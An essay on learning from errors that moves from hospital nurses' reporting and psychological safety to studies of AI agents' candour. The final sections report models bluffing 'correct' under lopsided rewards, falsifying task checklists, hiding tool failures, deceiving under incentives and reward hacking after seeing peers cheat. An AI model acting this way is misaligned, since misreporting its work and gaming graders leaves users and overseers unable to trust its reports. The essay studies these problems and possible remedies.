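In an experiment described in the dissertation *Self-regulatory processes in error management training*, people who followed instructions to avoid errors did better during training but worse on new tasks afterwards. A company that judges courses by how well people do during training may therefore choose the wrong one.

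The kind of task matters just as much. Step-by-step instructions may work about as well as error management training, and take less time, when nurses need to learn one fixed procedure for one pump. But if the hospital keeps buying different pumps, nurses who have practiced recovering from errors should find it easier to figure out the next model.

Clear feedback probably matters too, because people can't learn from an error they don't notice. But the difference between clear and unclear feedback narrowly missed statistical significance, and the researchers had some trouble agreeing on which tasks gave clear feedback.

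The last row of the table is the best test of whether telling people that errors are useful helps, since both groups work without step-by-step guidance. The advantage of 0.19 is small, and it is statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level only if you ignore the possibility that this encouragement does harm. In seven of those 13 studies, researchers also told at least one comparison group to avoid errors, so some of the advantage may come from the harm done by that instruction. *Integrating Errors into the Training Process* (Heimbeck, Frese and colleagues, 2003) reports a cleaner test, a randomized experiment with 87 people in which those who explored with encouragement did better than those who explored without it.

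The early studies also seem to overstate the advantage. All six from before 1995 found an advantage of at least 0.95, but only one of the 18 later studies did, and the unweighted average of those 18 is about 0.33. Part of the drop is probably due to tougher comparisons in the later studies, because all six early studies used step-by-step training for comparison. The early studies were also small, so their estimates were imprecise.

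Keith and Frese also counted only the hardest test when a study used tests of different difficulty. They had a theoretical reason, but this choice raises the average effect if the training helps most with hard tasks.

Two studies found clear disadvantages to error management training. People learning to search an electronic database did 0.73 standard deviations worse with it than with guidance, and people in a decision-making simulation did 0.44 standard deviations worse with it than those who explored without encouragement to make errors. Beginners may learn little from search results because they can't easily tell whether a list of records is a good one.

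Most participants were students, and 21 of the 24 studies taught software or database searching. The other three used decision-making tasks on a computer. None of the 24 studies measured how people later performed in their jobs. A mistake in PowerPoint can be undone in seconds, unlike many mistakes in patient care.

Hospitals can let staff make errors in a simulator, or teach them using other people's errors. Keith and Frese describe an experiment by Joung and colleagues in which firefighters studied stories of real incidents. Those whose stories included an officer's mistakes, such as underestimating the resources needed, later spotted more problems in new scenarios than those who had studied success stories.

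*A framework for learning from erroneous examples and meta-analysis of empirical research* (2025) covers 177 results from 42 papers on learning from other people's errors. People learned more from faulty examples when they also got an explanation of the error or a prompt to explain it themselves. A hospital may therefore teach its staff more by explaining how two of last month's dosing errors happened than by circulating a list of them all.

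### Nurses who fix everything themselves

Error management training prepares people to resolve problems on their own. Hospital nurses are already very good at this, which is partly why hospitals learn so little from what goes wrong.

Tucker and Edmondson (2003), in *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, watched 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours. They chose eight of the hospitals for their reputation for excellent nursing. They saw 194 process failures, about one every 75 minutes. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting to give a patient his drugs for a whole shift. The other 166 were what they call problems, where something prevented a nurse from doing a task as planned, usually because a drug, a piece of equipment or information was missing or wrong.

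For 93 percent of the problems, the nurse did only what was needed to continue caring for the patient. One night nurse ran out of clean linen and took several sets from another unit so that her colleagues would have some too. This was kind and efficient, but it left the other unit short, and whoever was responsible for supplying the linen didn't hear about the shortage.

Tucker and Edmondson counted a response as doing more even if the nurse only drew somebody's attention to the problem and didn't find its cause. Still, only 7 percent of the nurses' responses qualified. In one, a new nurse from intensive care had moved a sleeping child to the cancer ward and left him on his special bed, which intensive care needed back. The cancer nurse returned the bed, then phoned the other unit's manager so that it wouldn't happen again, and began by saying that she didn't want to get anyone in trouble.

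The observers may have missed some attempts to do more, such as a nurse mentioning the linen at a staff meeting the following week. But the finding would change only if they had missed a great many.

Fear of blame may explain some of these quick fixes, but it can't fully explain them, because running out of linen is much less embarrassing than giving a wrong dose. Of the nurses interviewed, 70 percent thought their manager expected them to cope with daily disruptions on their own, and asking for help could look incompetent. Nurses also preferred to ask people they were close to, even when somebody else was better placed to correct the problem.

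Tucker and Edmondson blame three things that hospitals usually consider strengths. Nurses learn to take personal responsibility for the problems they encounter. Hospitals staff their wards efficiently, so nobody has spare time to look for causes. Hospitals also empower nurses to work without close supervision, so there is often no manager nearby with the authority to resolve problems with another department.

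Even considering only time, a quick fix can make sense for a nurse but be bad for the ward. Nurses spent an average of 33 minutes per eight-hour shift dealing with failures, or about five minutes per failure. As a hypothetical example, suppose each of 30 nurses on a ward runs out of linen once a month and spends five minutes finding more, and one of them could end the shortages by spending an hour with the laundry. She would need a year to recover that hour, but the ward would save two and a half hours every month.

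In van Dyck and colleagues' terms, these nurses practiced half of error management. They detected failures quickly and limited the damage, but the hospital didn't learn from the failures. Greater psychological safety would make it easier for a nurse to phone another department's manager, but it wouldn't give the nurse an hour to deal with the laundry problem.

Tucker and Edmondson recommend that managers be available on the ward for at least part of every shift, help nurses look for the causes of problems, and act on the nurses' suggestions. Managers were more likely to hear about problems when they were physically present. One nurse recalled that colleagues on her floor used to propose changes, but "no one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying."

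## Psychological safety combined with high standards

Managers who want to hear about mistakes have to make it safe to admit them, but many worry that a team safe from blame will stop trying. Peter Cappelli, a management professor at Wharton, raises this objection in Knowledge at Wharton's *The Downside of Psychological Safety in the Workplace*. He asks whether you can imagine getting a bad but deserved appraisal from your boss and still feeling psychologically safe. He suspects that people feel very safe only when they expect no serious consequences for poor work.

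In *Psychological Safety Does Not Equal “Anything Goes”*, Edmondson writes that people commonly mistake psychological safety for lower standards or less accountability. She treats safety and standards as separate dimensions. A nurse can know that she must check every wristband and that nobody will humiliate her if she admits she forgot one. A bad appraisal may upset her without making her afraid to report her next mistake, unless her boss based the appraisal on mistakes she had reported herself.

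### Four combinations

If safety and standards are separate, a team can have both, only one, or neither. NeuroLeadership Institute's *Psychological Safety and Accountability* describes Edmondson's names for the four combinations. The last column of the table is an invented example in which a nurse on each of four wards gives a wrong dose.

| Zone | Psychological safety | Accountability | What the nurse might do |
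|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | High | High | Tells her colleagues, who check the patient and find out why it happened |
| Comfort | High | Low | Tells her colleagues, who console her and change nothing |
| Anxiety | Low | High | Watches the patient herself and hopes nobody finds out |
| Apathy | Low | Low | Finishes her shift and says nothing |

Writers use "standards" and "accountability" interchangeably for the second dimension, but standards are how good the work has to be, while accountability means having to answer for whether it was good enough. A ward can have strict rules without anyone checking that staff follow them. The objection is mainly about accountability, because it assumes that people work hard when someone will judge them.

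The grid is a conceptual scheme, and drawing it doesn't show that real teams behave as the labels suggest. To find out, researchers would have to measure both dimensions in the same teams and estimate something like this:

performance = *a* + *b* × safety + *c* × standards + *d* × safety × standards

The effect of one more point of safety is then *b* + *d* × standards. If *d* is zero and both *b* and *c* are positive, teams in the learning zone do best, but only because they benefit separately from safety and from high standards, and comfortable teams still do better than apathetic ones. The objection is that safety does harm when standards are low, which would make *b* negative. Edmondson claims that safety helps when standards are high. Both could be right, but researchers can't find out by measuring only safety.

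### The double bind on a nursing ward

The more a head nurse insists on safety protocols, the worse it looks to have broken one, so a nurse who skipped a step has more reason to hide it. But if the head nurse keeps saying that it is fine to admit skipped steps, some nurses may conclude that the steps don't matter much. Leroy, Dierynck and colleagues call this a double bind between following protocols and speaking up when someone breaks them (*Behavioral integrity for safety, priority of safety, psychological safety, and patient safety*, 2012).

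The researchers surveyed 580 nurses and 54 head nurses from 54 nursing teams in four Belgian hospitals. The nurses rated Edmondson's statements about psychological safety and also rated how much priority their team gave to safety, for example whether they had to ignore some aspects of safety to get the work done. Infection Control Today's *Patient Safety Improves When Leaders Walk the Safety Talk* (2012) adds that the researchers looked at errors six months later. According to Montgomery and colleagues, they used the number of treatment errors that nurses had reported to the head nurse, counting only errors that had harmed a patient.

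Teams that gave safety a higher priority had fewer reported errors, while teams with more psychological safety had more reported errors. The link between priority of safety and the number of reported errors was also stronger in teams with high psychological safety.

That last result could appear even if rules work equally well on all teams, because open teams disclose a larger share of their errors. Suppose making safety a high priority cuts a team's errors from 40 to 20, whatever its climate. Reports would then fall from 4 to 2 on a fearful team that discloses 10 percent of its errors, and from 24 to 12 on an open team that discloses 60 percent. The open team's reports fall by 12 and the fearful team's by only 2, although errors halve on both. The result is therefore better evidence that reports track real errors more closely on open teams than that openness makes protocols more effective.

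Fewer reports on strict teams could also mean that strictness made nurses hide their errors. If so, the drop should have been largest on teams where people already felt unsafe, but it was largest where they felt safe. This is only weak evidence against hiding, because a team that reports almost nothing can't report much less. When Infection Control Today writes that the emphasis on safety "resulted in a reduction in patient treatment errors", it treats a count of reports as a count of errors and a correlation as a cause.

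Leroy's team counted errors that nurses had reported to the head nurse. This matters because several studies that counted formal incident reports found fewer reports from units with better climates. In Jung's radiation department, senior doctors took problems straight to a manager instead of filing a form. The hospital's reporting system would have missed those problems, but Leroy's method could have counted them.

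Leroy and colleagues think leaders can ease the double bind through behavioral integrity, which means matching their actions to their words. Their survey included the statement that the head nurse always practices the safety protocols she preaches. If she checks wristbands even on a frantic night, her nurses can believe that the rule is serious. They can also believe her promise to treat honest admissions fairly if she keeps it. Teams whose head nurse scored higher on integrity gave safety higher priority and had more psychological safety. In a study by Halbesleben's team, behavioral integrity was also associated with fuller reporting of nurses' own injuries.

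Integrity would more obviously raise the priority of safety than make people feel safe. A head nurse who promises to punish every departure from protocol, and always does, has integrity, but her nurses would be wise to keep quiet about their mistakes. Integrity probably eases the double bind only when the leader has promised something that makes it safer to report errors.

### Less fear, but fewer hours

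*Slacking Off in Comfort* (Deng, Leung and colleagues, 2019) argues that psychological safety has two opposite effects. It makes people less afraid of failing, so they take more useful risks, such as proposing a change. But it may also make them feel that nobody is judging their work, and research on groups shows that people often put in less effort when nobody is monitoring them. Edmondson warned in 2004 that people who are too comfortable with each other may chat at the expense of their work.

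Their first study was a survey of 347 employees in 80 work groups in China. Employees rated their group's psychological safety and their own fear of failure and work motivation. Supervisors rated how much each group spoke up with suggestions and how much it learned. The table shows the estimated difference in those ratings for each extra point of psychological safety, on seven-point scales.

| Outcome | Through less fear of failure | Through less motivation | Together |
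|---|---|---|---|
| Speaking up | +0.18 | −0.14 | +0.04 |
| Learning behavior | +0.16 | −0.22 | −0.05 |

The two paths nearly cancel out. Before any adjustment, psychological safety correlated only .03 with speaking up and .10 with learning, whereas Edmondson found a correlation of .60 with learning at the furniture company when outside managers did the rating. With 80 groups, the approximate 95 percent interval around .10 runs from −.12 to .31, so chance in this sample can't easily explain the gap. Something about these workplaces, or about how supervisors rated learning, was different.

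The employees' moods can't explain why safer groups reported less motivation, since a good mood would push both ratings up.

The weak point in Deng and colleagues' research is the measure of motivation, which consisted of five statements about long hours. One was about always being the first to arrive and the last to leave, so four colleagues who all arrive at eight and work equally hard should all disagree with it. Long hours can also come from fear. Groups that were more afraid of failure reported longer hours (r = .28), and people who dread being seen to leave early may stay late without getting much done. Cause and effect could also be reversed, because someone who thinks she works longer than her colleagues may feel that they don't value her.

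In the second study, an experiment, 288 Chinese students formed 96 groups of three, imagined that they worked for a consulting firm and brainstormed ways to improve teaching at their university. The researchers randomly gave each group a description of its climate and of its firm:

1. In the high-safety condition, they described a group that was adventurous, worked by trial and error and made no negative comments about mistakes.
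2. In the low-safety condition, they described a group that valued accuracy and consistency, and whose members monitored each other and criticized mistakes. After a practice task, the students also had to pick their worst performer, criticize that person and send them out of the group for a while.
3. They told half of the groups in each condition that their firm prized cooperation, and the other half that it prized individual effort and competition.

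In the competitive firms, students in the safe groups reported slightly less motivation than those in the unsafe groups (4.90 against 5.20 on a seven-point scale). Deng and colleagues estimate that this lower motivation slowed the safe groups by about 40 seconds on a task that took eight and a half minutes on average. In the cooperative firms, safety made no significant difference to motivation but clearly reduced fear. Across all groups, the effect on motivation was not significant.

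Random assignment makes this better causal evidence than the survey. But it is hard to say what caused the effect, because the low-safety groups had a standard of accuracy and colleagues who watched whether they met it, as well as fear. In Edmondson's terms, the experiment compared something like the comfort zone with something like the anxiety zone and left out the learning zone, where members would monitor each other's work without throwing anyone out. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop in motivation to reduced accountability, but they did not measure accountability and recommend that later studies do.

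After the brainstorming, the students in the same experiment rated their own group on Edmondson's seven statements. In a result that has had less attention, groups that rated themselves safer also reported more motivation (a correlation of .23) and spent longer on the task (.24), which the researchers timed themselves. Both correlations are significant. Self-rated safety wasn't randomly assigned, so perhaps groups that got on well simply stayed longer. Still, the result counts against the claim that feeling safe makes people slack off, and suggests that the monitoring or the threat of expulsion may have produced the extra effort in the unsafe groups.

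### Routine work

Cappelli's objection rests mainly on Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli (2023), *The limits of psychological safety*. They argue that psychological safety helps with work that needs new ideas, but that most jobs consist largely of routine tasks. In an American database of 923 occupations, innovation was among the top five requirements for only 20. They expect very high psychological safety to harm routine work by drawing attention toward novel projects and encouraging people to experiment with procedures they should follow.

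They tested this in five studies:

- 474 employees of 11 knowledge-based companies, whose supervisors rated their work
- 301 nurses at one hospital, using their performance appraisals
- 365 employees of a biomedical company, whose supervisors rated their work
- 82 units of a high-tech company, whose supervisors rated the units
- 229 shops of a retail chain over four years, using revenue per hour and ratings by people who posed as customers

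They report that performance rose with psychological safety up to a moderate level and fell beyond it. They also examined collective accountability, the shared experience of having to answer for the group's decisions and actions. They report that high psychological safety did less harm where collective accountability was strong, because accountability turned people's attention back to their routine tasks.

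*האם מתן ביטחון פסיכולוגי לעובדים תמיד מועיל לביצועי עובדים?* (Eldor and Hodor, 2024), a Hebrew article for managers, reports the points at which the relationship between psychological safety and performance turned negative in three workplaces. On a seven-point scale, the point was 5.3 for nurses' routine work and 5.5 for the quality of their service. On five-point scales, it was 3.4 for the drug company's employees, 3.6 for service in the shops and 4.1 for their sales.

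These are not extreme scores. Teams at the furniture company Edmondson studied averaged 5.25, so if the nurses' figure held there, nearly half of them might already have been too safe. That would be hard to reconcile with the studies Frazier and colleagues pooled, in which safer teams performed better on average.

Psych Safety's *The Limits of Psychological Safety* disputes that the data show a decline. Psych Safety sells training in psychological safety, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main criticisms concern published figures that other researchers can check. Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli used a method that estimates how steeply performance rises or falls at each level of safety, so their graphs show slopes. If a slope shrinks but stays above zero, extra safety still improves performance, but by less than before.

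In the three studies for which the paper gives a percentile, the slope turns negative only at the 97th percentile or higher. In a sample of 365 people, about 11 would be above the 97th percentile. The paper gives no interval or test to show that a downturn among so few people is more than chance. The turning points in the Hebrew article seem much too low to match these percentiles, possibly because they mark where the slope begins to fall, not where performance does.

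The paper's other analysis adds a squared term to an ordinary regression:

performance = *a* + *b* × safety + *c* × safety²

If performance rises and then falls, *c* must be negative. According to Psych Safety, it was positive for six of the seven outcomes, which would mean the benefit of safety grows as safety increases. At least one of the two analyses must be wrong about the shape of the curve.

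The evidence on accountability is also mixed. Three of the five studies tested it on a total of four outcomes, and only one outcome showed the predicted decline at the usual 5 percent level. The best evidence comes from the shops, because their sales and service were measured without relying on supervisors' opinions. Where accountability was low, shops with more psychological safety had poorer service and lower productivity. If that is right, it supports Edmondson's warning about the comfort zone and goes further, since these shops did worse than those with neither safety nor accountability. However, the finding comes from a single retail chain, and Psych Safety points out that the pattern isn't an inverted U.

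None of the five studies measured the distraction that is supposed to cause the harm, or how routine the work was. The work in 11 knowledge-based companies and a biomedical start-up seems unlikely to have been mostly routine.

Supervisors' ratings have a problem similar to that of counts of reported errors. Suppose two nurses each make four mistakes a year. One works on a ward with very high psychological safety and tells her manager about three of them, while the other tells nobody. Managers who rate them on the mistakes they know about will give the candid nurse the lower score. Performance would then seem to fall at high levels of psychological safety, even though both nurses do equally good work. Nothing in the studies shows that this happened, and it couldn't explain the results from the shops, but appraisals of nurses seem particularly vulnerable to this bias.

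### Candor or comfort

A common reply is that these critics are attacking something other than psychological safety. Lean Blog's *No, You Can't Have Too Much Psychological Safety at Work* (2024) argues that psychological safety means candor, and that you can't have too much of that. The critics do often talk about comfort. According to Fortune (2023), Cappelli warned that a "no bad ideas" culture could make people think poor performance has no consequences. Edmondson's definition doesn't rule out criticizing ideas or holding people responsible for poor performance. On a psychologically safe team, colleagues can tell each other that an idea is bad.

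This argument answers some of what Cappelli told journalists, but not the data. Deng's team used Edmondson's seven statements, and so did Eldor and Hodor in the three workplaces they describe. If those statements measure general comfort, they also measured it in many of the studies that found benefits. Defenders can't reject the questionnaire only when the results are bad. They also can't define psychological safety as whatever amount of candor is useful, because then no evidence could count against it.

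The questionnaire probably measures both comfort and candor. A person can agree that teammates value her skills, and that nobody would undermine her, because the office is pleasant. The statements about mistakes, tough problems and asking for help are closer to candor. Researchers could analyze the two groups of statements separately. If comfort reduces effort and candor doesn't, only high scores on the first group should be associated with poorer work.

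A stronger reply is that neither Deng's team nor Eldor, Hodor and Cappelli measured whether people admitted their mistakes. Cappelli is right that you don't want your nurse to try something different when she gives a drug, but she can be expected both to follow the protocol and to report any departure from it. Strict protocols also make reports more useful, because everyone can tell exactly what went wrong. Of the studies in this section, only the one by Leroy's team measured psychological safety, standards and reported errors, and it found that leaders whose teams had more psychological safety tended to have teams with higher standards too.

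The two sides agree on more than their headlines suggest. Eldor and Hodor write that low psychological safety harms performance in any job. The 2023 paper also says that psychological safety doesn't imply that employees shouldn't be held accountable for poor performance. But in a 2024 Harvard Business Review article for managers, Cappelli and Eldor wrote that avoiding very high safety is simpler than balancing it with accountability.

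Eldor and Hodor suggest that managers can encourage some parts of psychological safety, such as asking for help, and be less tolerant of mistakes. In work that requires strict compliance with procedures, they write, the best response to the statement that mistakes are not held against you is clearly "not true". That statement matters most for error reporting, and giving drugs is this kind of work. A hospital that took the advice might get more careful nurses, but it would also give them a reason to hide the errors they still made. Managers would then hear about fewer mistakes and might well rate the nurses' performance higher.

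## What makes an AI agent candid: training rewards or its surroundings

Managers who rate nurses only on known mistakes give lower scores to nurses who report their own. Developers can penalize candor in an AI agent the same way. Suppose a grader gives an agent one point for a program that seems to work and nothing for admitting that the program doesn't work. The agent loses a point by being honest whenever a false claim of success would have fooled the grader.

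The argument that such training makes agents less candid borrows its first step from research on people:

1. People disclose fewer errors when disclosure costs them something.
2. Training makes low-scoring outputs rarer.
3. So an agent that scores lower for admitting failure will admit fewer failures.

The conclusion follows from the second step alone, given two conditions. The grader must sometimes mistake a failure for a success, because otherwise a false claim scores no better than an admission. The model must also produce both false claims and admissions during training, because the algorithm can only make a message more or less common if it sometimes occurs.

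When both conditions hold, even a tiny chance of success can outweigh honesty. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026) points out that if only success earns reward, a long-shot attempt always beats a safe fallback such as declining to act, because even an attempt that works one time in a thousand earns more on average than a fallback that earns nothing.

### Habits without fear

A nurse who hides a wrong dose is thinking about what her manager will do, but an AI agent that hides a failed repair may not be predicting any consequences. Its habits come from its reward history, the pattern of scores in training that made some behaviors more likely than others. This explanation doesn't require the agent to feel fear, and it means the agent can keep claiming success even where nobody would penalize it for admitting failure.

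A new manager can promise to treat mistakes fairly, and a nurse who believes her may speak up the next day. A developer can write the same promise into an agent's instructions, but that doesn't change the rewards that shaped the agent in training. The promise's effect depends on how the agent learned in training to respond to such text.

Unless a developer gives an agent a memory or retrains it, it also starts each task with the same habits, so a harsh reaction to a reported mistake doesn't teach it to keep quiet next time, as it can teach staff on a ward. A ward usually has a few people who report mistakes whatever happens, whereas every copy of an agent has the same tendencies.

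Developers have one advantage over hospitals, which is that they can write the scoring program so that admitting a mistake has no effect on the score for the task. A hospital can promise a nurse that admitting a mistake won't hurt her career, but it can't stop her manager from remembering it.

### When training teaches a model to bluff

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) worked out in *Honesty Is a Race* when rewards of this kind make a model dishonest. In one of their experiments, small language models judged whether short Python programs were correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which a test can confirm. It could also answer "correct", but tests can't prove that a program has no bugs.

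The model received a reward of *b* for every answer of "correct", which was not checked, and *r* for an answer of "buggy" if its input exposed a fault. Bluffing "correct" on a buggy program therefore always earned *b*, while an honest attempt earned *pr* on average, where *p* is the probability that the model found an input exposing the fault.

The training algorithm samples several answers to the same question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In a group of *n* answers that includes *k* bluffs, the expected scores relative to that average are

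bluff: (*n* − *k*)/*n* × (*b* − *pr*)

honest attempt: *k*/*n* × (*pr* − *b*)

Suppose two of eight answers are bluffs, the rewards for a proven fault and for "correct" are both 1, and honest attempts succeed 70 percent of the time. On average, a bluff then scores 0.225 above the group's mean and an honest attempt scores 0.075 below it, so training makes bluffs more common even though most honest attempts succeed. To reverse this, the reward for a proven fault must be more than 1/0.7, or about 1.43, times the reward for "correct". In general, training should preserve honesty if *pr*/*b* is above 1, where *p* is the chance that an honest attempt succeeds, *r* is the reward for a proven fault, and *b* is the reward for "correct".

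Bottman and Oblomkov tested this in seven conditions covering code, logic puzzles and school mathematics. They counted honesty as collapsed if a run ended with honest answers on at most 20 percent of the relevant items. No run with a ratio above 1 ended this way. In six conditions, they found a ratio below 1 at which every run collapsed.

When the ratio was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model's work was checked before it was rewarded. The researchers compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded honest answers at random, at the rate they had succeeded at the start. On one set of logic puzzles, at a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell in all four runs with the checker and then recovered to between 68 and 85 percent. It collapsed in all four lottery runs. A checker rewards only attempts that work, so the model learns to succeed more often, and honesty can become worthwhile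 before it disappears. The race in the paper's title is between this improvement and the loss of honesty.

The same rewards also had different effects depending on a model's earlier training. On harder puzzles, three runs that began at a ratio of 0.92 dropped to between 4 and 15 percent honest, and ended between 20 and 47 percent. Three other runs used identical rewards but started from a model already trained with a scheme that rewarded only valid proofs, and they never fell below 67 percent. The earlier training had made the model more skilled, which raised *p*, and had already settled its answers to the puzzles where the unchecked verdict is right.

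Too large a reward for reporting bad news can make a model report problems that don't exist. At a reward ratio of 3, the two code models called only 45 and 52 percent of the correct programs correct, down from 80 and 74 percent before training. A developer who rewards admissions too generously could likewise get confessions to failures that didn't happen.

The researchers also looked for signs that the models could still tell true from false after they had stopped saying so. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity on one set of logic puzzles. They then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one puzzle of each kind, the classifier still put them in the right order 92 to 99 percent of the time. But its scores had shifted toward the false answer, so with its original cutoff it misjudged most of the puzzles on which the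 models bluffed. In still registering the difference, the models were somewhat like a nurse who noticed an error and kept quiet, rather than one who never noticed it.

The models were small, with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and many settings had only one run. The models also judged programs somebody else had written, so the experiment didn't test self-reports. An agent reporting on its own repair does face similar incentives, because a claim that the repair fails on a particular input is easier to confirm than a claim that it works.

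### What an agent reads while it works

For an AI agent, the closest thing to team climate is the text it reads while working, including its instructions, any consequences they mention, tool results and messages from other agents. Researchers can change this text without changing the trained model. Nobody can change a hospital ward's climate in isolation, because a new manager also changes staffing, habits and much else.

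An early demonstration came from McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*. They gave OpenAI's models of the time a checklist of research tasks that had not all been done and could no longer be finished. After each attempt, they showed the model its low reward and told it to reflect on how to do better. In one transcript, a model first reported honestly that the checklist was incomplete, then reflected and claimed that everything was done. (The researchers had fine-tuned that particular model on two easier tasks that it could cheat on.)

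The smallest model, without any such fine-tuning, never falsified the checklist in 10,000 separate attempts, but it did so in 2 percent of the sequences in which it could reflect. The other models did so in up to 97 percent of such sequences. So showing a model its score can have some of the same effect within one conversation that training has over many. However, cheating was the only way to score well on this task, and these models are now old.

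Later studies tested agents on ordinary work without the reward. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) found that all 11 agents it tested sometimes did not disclose failures in simple reading, writing and search tasks, although no user had encouraged them to hide anything.

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) varied how a tool's failure appeared to the agent. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model, for facts it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and made the tool return something unusable. They called an answer dishonest if it gave a value without warning that the value was unreliable, or gave a false reason for not answering.

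| What the tool returned | Dishonest answers |
|---|---|
| An explicit error, such as a timeout | 0% |
| "OK", but the data cut off before the value | 3.5% |
| "OK", but no data | 8.1% |
| "OK", but the needed field missing | 14.0% |
| "OK", but outdated data | 18.6% |
| "OK", but a garbled value | 23.3% |
| "OK", but the value replaced by "[REDACTED]" | 45.3% |

The model always reported a failure when the tool labeled it as one. This suggests that many of its other answers came from not recognizing the failure rather than from unwillingness to report it. "Dishonest" is also a harsh word for some of those answers, because if the model repeats a garbled string as the account balance, the user can see that something is wrong.

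Sethi's team got its most useful result by adding one sentence that required the model to state, before answering, whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED. Dishonest answers fell from 14.1 to 0.87 percent, with 92 of 688 items improving and one getting worse. None of the nine agent frameworks the researchers audited (software that developers use to build agents) includes instructions for the model on what to do when a tool fails. An incident form with no box for "I don't know" would have a similar effect on a hospital ward. The added sentence gives the model a way to report a failure and also makes it check the result, so the experiment can't show which matters more.

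Letting agents stop seems to help too. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) explicitly told agents that they could quit when they lacked confidence. Safety ratings rose by an average of 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 3, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. But quitting happens before the harm, and an agent that readily quits may still hide a mistake it has already made.

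### Threats, prizes and gaps in checking

If agents were like frightened nurses, threats should make them least honest. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DecepEval*, wrote two versions of each of 1,532 tasks, one neutral and one with an added inducement to deceive. The inducements were of four kinds:

- pressure, such as a warning that missing a deadline could get the agent replaced
- incentive, such as a ranking or a reward
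- opportunity, such as a system that trusts the agent's own account of its work
- conflict, such as an order to preserve an earlier conclusion that new evidence contradicts

Across nine models and three types of task, the inducements raised the share of deceptive runs by an average of about 42 percentage points. In the tasks that involved reporting tool results, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, and pressure produced the least in seven. Removing every threat would address the main reason hospital nurses give for keeping quiet, but it might address only the weakest influence on an AI agent.

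Tools in this study returned explicit error messages when they failed, so unnoticed failures can't explain as much of the misreporting as they could in the Gemini experiment. Obedience might explain some of it, since an agent told to preserve the original conclusion is misreporting partly because somebody asked it to. In the longest tasks, Grok 4.5's share of deceptive runs rose from 3 percent to over 99 percent, which is hard to attribute to a subtle temptation.

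The researchers also combined inducements for one model, Claude Opus 5. It deceived in 58.7 percent of runs with an incentive alone and in 19.3 percent with all four inducements. Explicit refusals rose from 24.2 to 57.0 percent, so most of the improvement came from refusing the task rather than doing it and reporting honestly. The model apparently treated the combination as a sign that something was wrong, but treated a single incentive as ordinary work.

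### Other agents' messages

Nurses learn what is safe partly by watching colleagues, and some agents also respond to what other agents report. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which coding agents worked in teams on tasks with a test that contradicted the instructions. In some teams, a scripted member admitted in a message that it had got around its own broken test. Some agents that cheated after reading such a message justified their cheating as "the team norm".

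Putting agents in a team without such a message changed little, and the message had no effect on the three models that cheated most. Real agents hardly talked to each other, with only 11 posts across 140 teams that had a cheating peer. One agent told the user about its workaround and added that other agents had reported doing the same, which shows that agents can use a team norm to excuse bad work without hiding it.

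What the system accepts may influence agents more than what other agents tell them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way that the task's designer didn't want. Agents that seldom cheated when alone began to cheat once they could see in the record that an automated check had accepted another agent's cheat. A warning from an honest agent reduced the cheating, but most agents still cheated.

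Comparing AI agents with people can easily mislead. *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) tested language models in the role of auditors while a superior, a colleague or a client pushed them to change a judgment. Under three of the four pressures tested, the models reacted in the opposite way to people in the classic experiments. Human auditors under pressure from a superior lean toward approving the accounts, but several of the models gave way only when the superior pushed for a more cautious estimate.

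Surroundings affect how candid a model is, sometimes within a single conversation. But training determines how strongly a model responds to them, which is presumably why the same prize affects different models so differently. To separate the two influences, researchers would have to train copies of one model under different rewards, some that penalize admissions and some that don't, and then test each copy with both threatening and welcoming instructions. None of these experiments did that. If welcoming instructions made both groups equally candid, developers could rely on instructions; otherwise, they would have to change the rewards.

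### Confessions that can't lower the main score

OpenAI has tried changing the rewards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to produce a second output after its answer. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers the user, and a grader scores the answer for correctness, helpfulness, safety and so on.
2. A system message asks for a confession.
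3. The model lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.
4. A separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score never affects the score for the answer.

A model that cheated on a test therefore keeps the points it got by cheating and earns more by admitting it. Under just culture, a manager would still discipline a nurse for a reckless shortcut, but confession training doesn't reduce the model's reward for taking one. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behavior and don't prevent it. If developers began to penalize the answer whenever the model confessed, the model would again be penalized for honesty. They could instead fix the flaw in the test that let the model cheat, as a sensible hospital fixes the problem that a near miss reveals.

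Rewarding a confession can also change the model's answers, even when the two are scored separately, because the same internal numbers produce both. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids this by putting honest reporting in an add-on that is switched off while the model does its main work.

OpenAI reports that in tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model broke its instructions and failed to confess in an average of 4.4 percent of cases. As worded, that is a share of all cases, including those in which the model behaved well. If the model misbehaved in a quarter of all cases, for example, it failed to confess in about 18 percent of the cases where it misbehaved.

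### Why honesty might be the easy way to score

Training can favor honest confessions even when a model could fool the confession grader as easily as the grader of its original work. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a hard programming task on which a model has a 10 percent chance of writing a solution that passes the tests and a 50 percent chance of tricking the grader. Training will favor the trick. Now suppose that a false confession would also fool its grader 50 percent of the time. An honest confession, which shows how the trick worked, might convince the grader 90 percent of the time (a figure added here for illustration), so training will favor honesty.

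Honest confessions only need to be accepted more often than false ones. The researchers expect that they usually will be, because a model that cheated has the evidence at hand, and because checking one specific admission is easier than searching an answer for possible problems.

OpenAI tested the idea with a grader that was bad at counting. One task was to write a letter from a chef whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model began writing "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whatever its real length. In OpenAI's example, the first sentence has 11 words and the second has 19. During training, the weak grader became worse at spotting answers that broke the rule. The same grader scored the confessions, yet they became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly every miscount.

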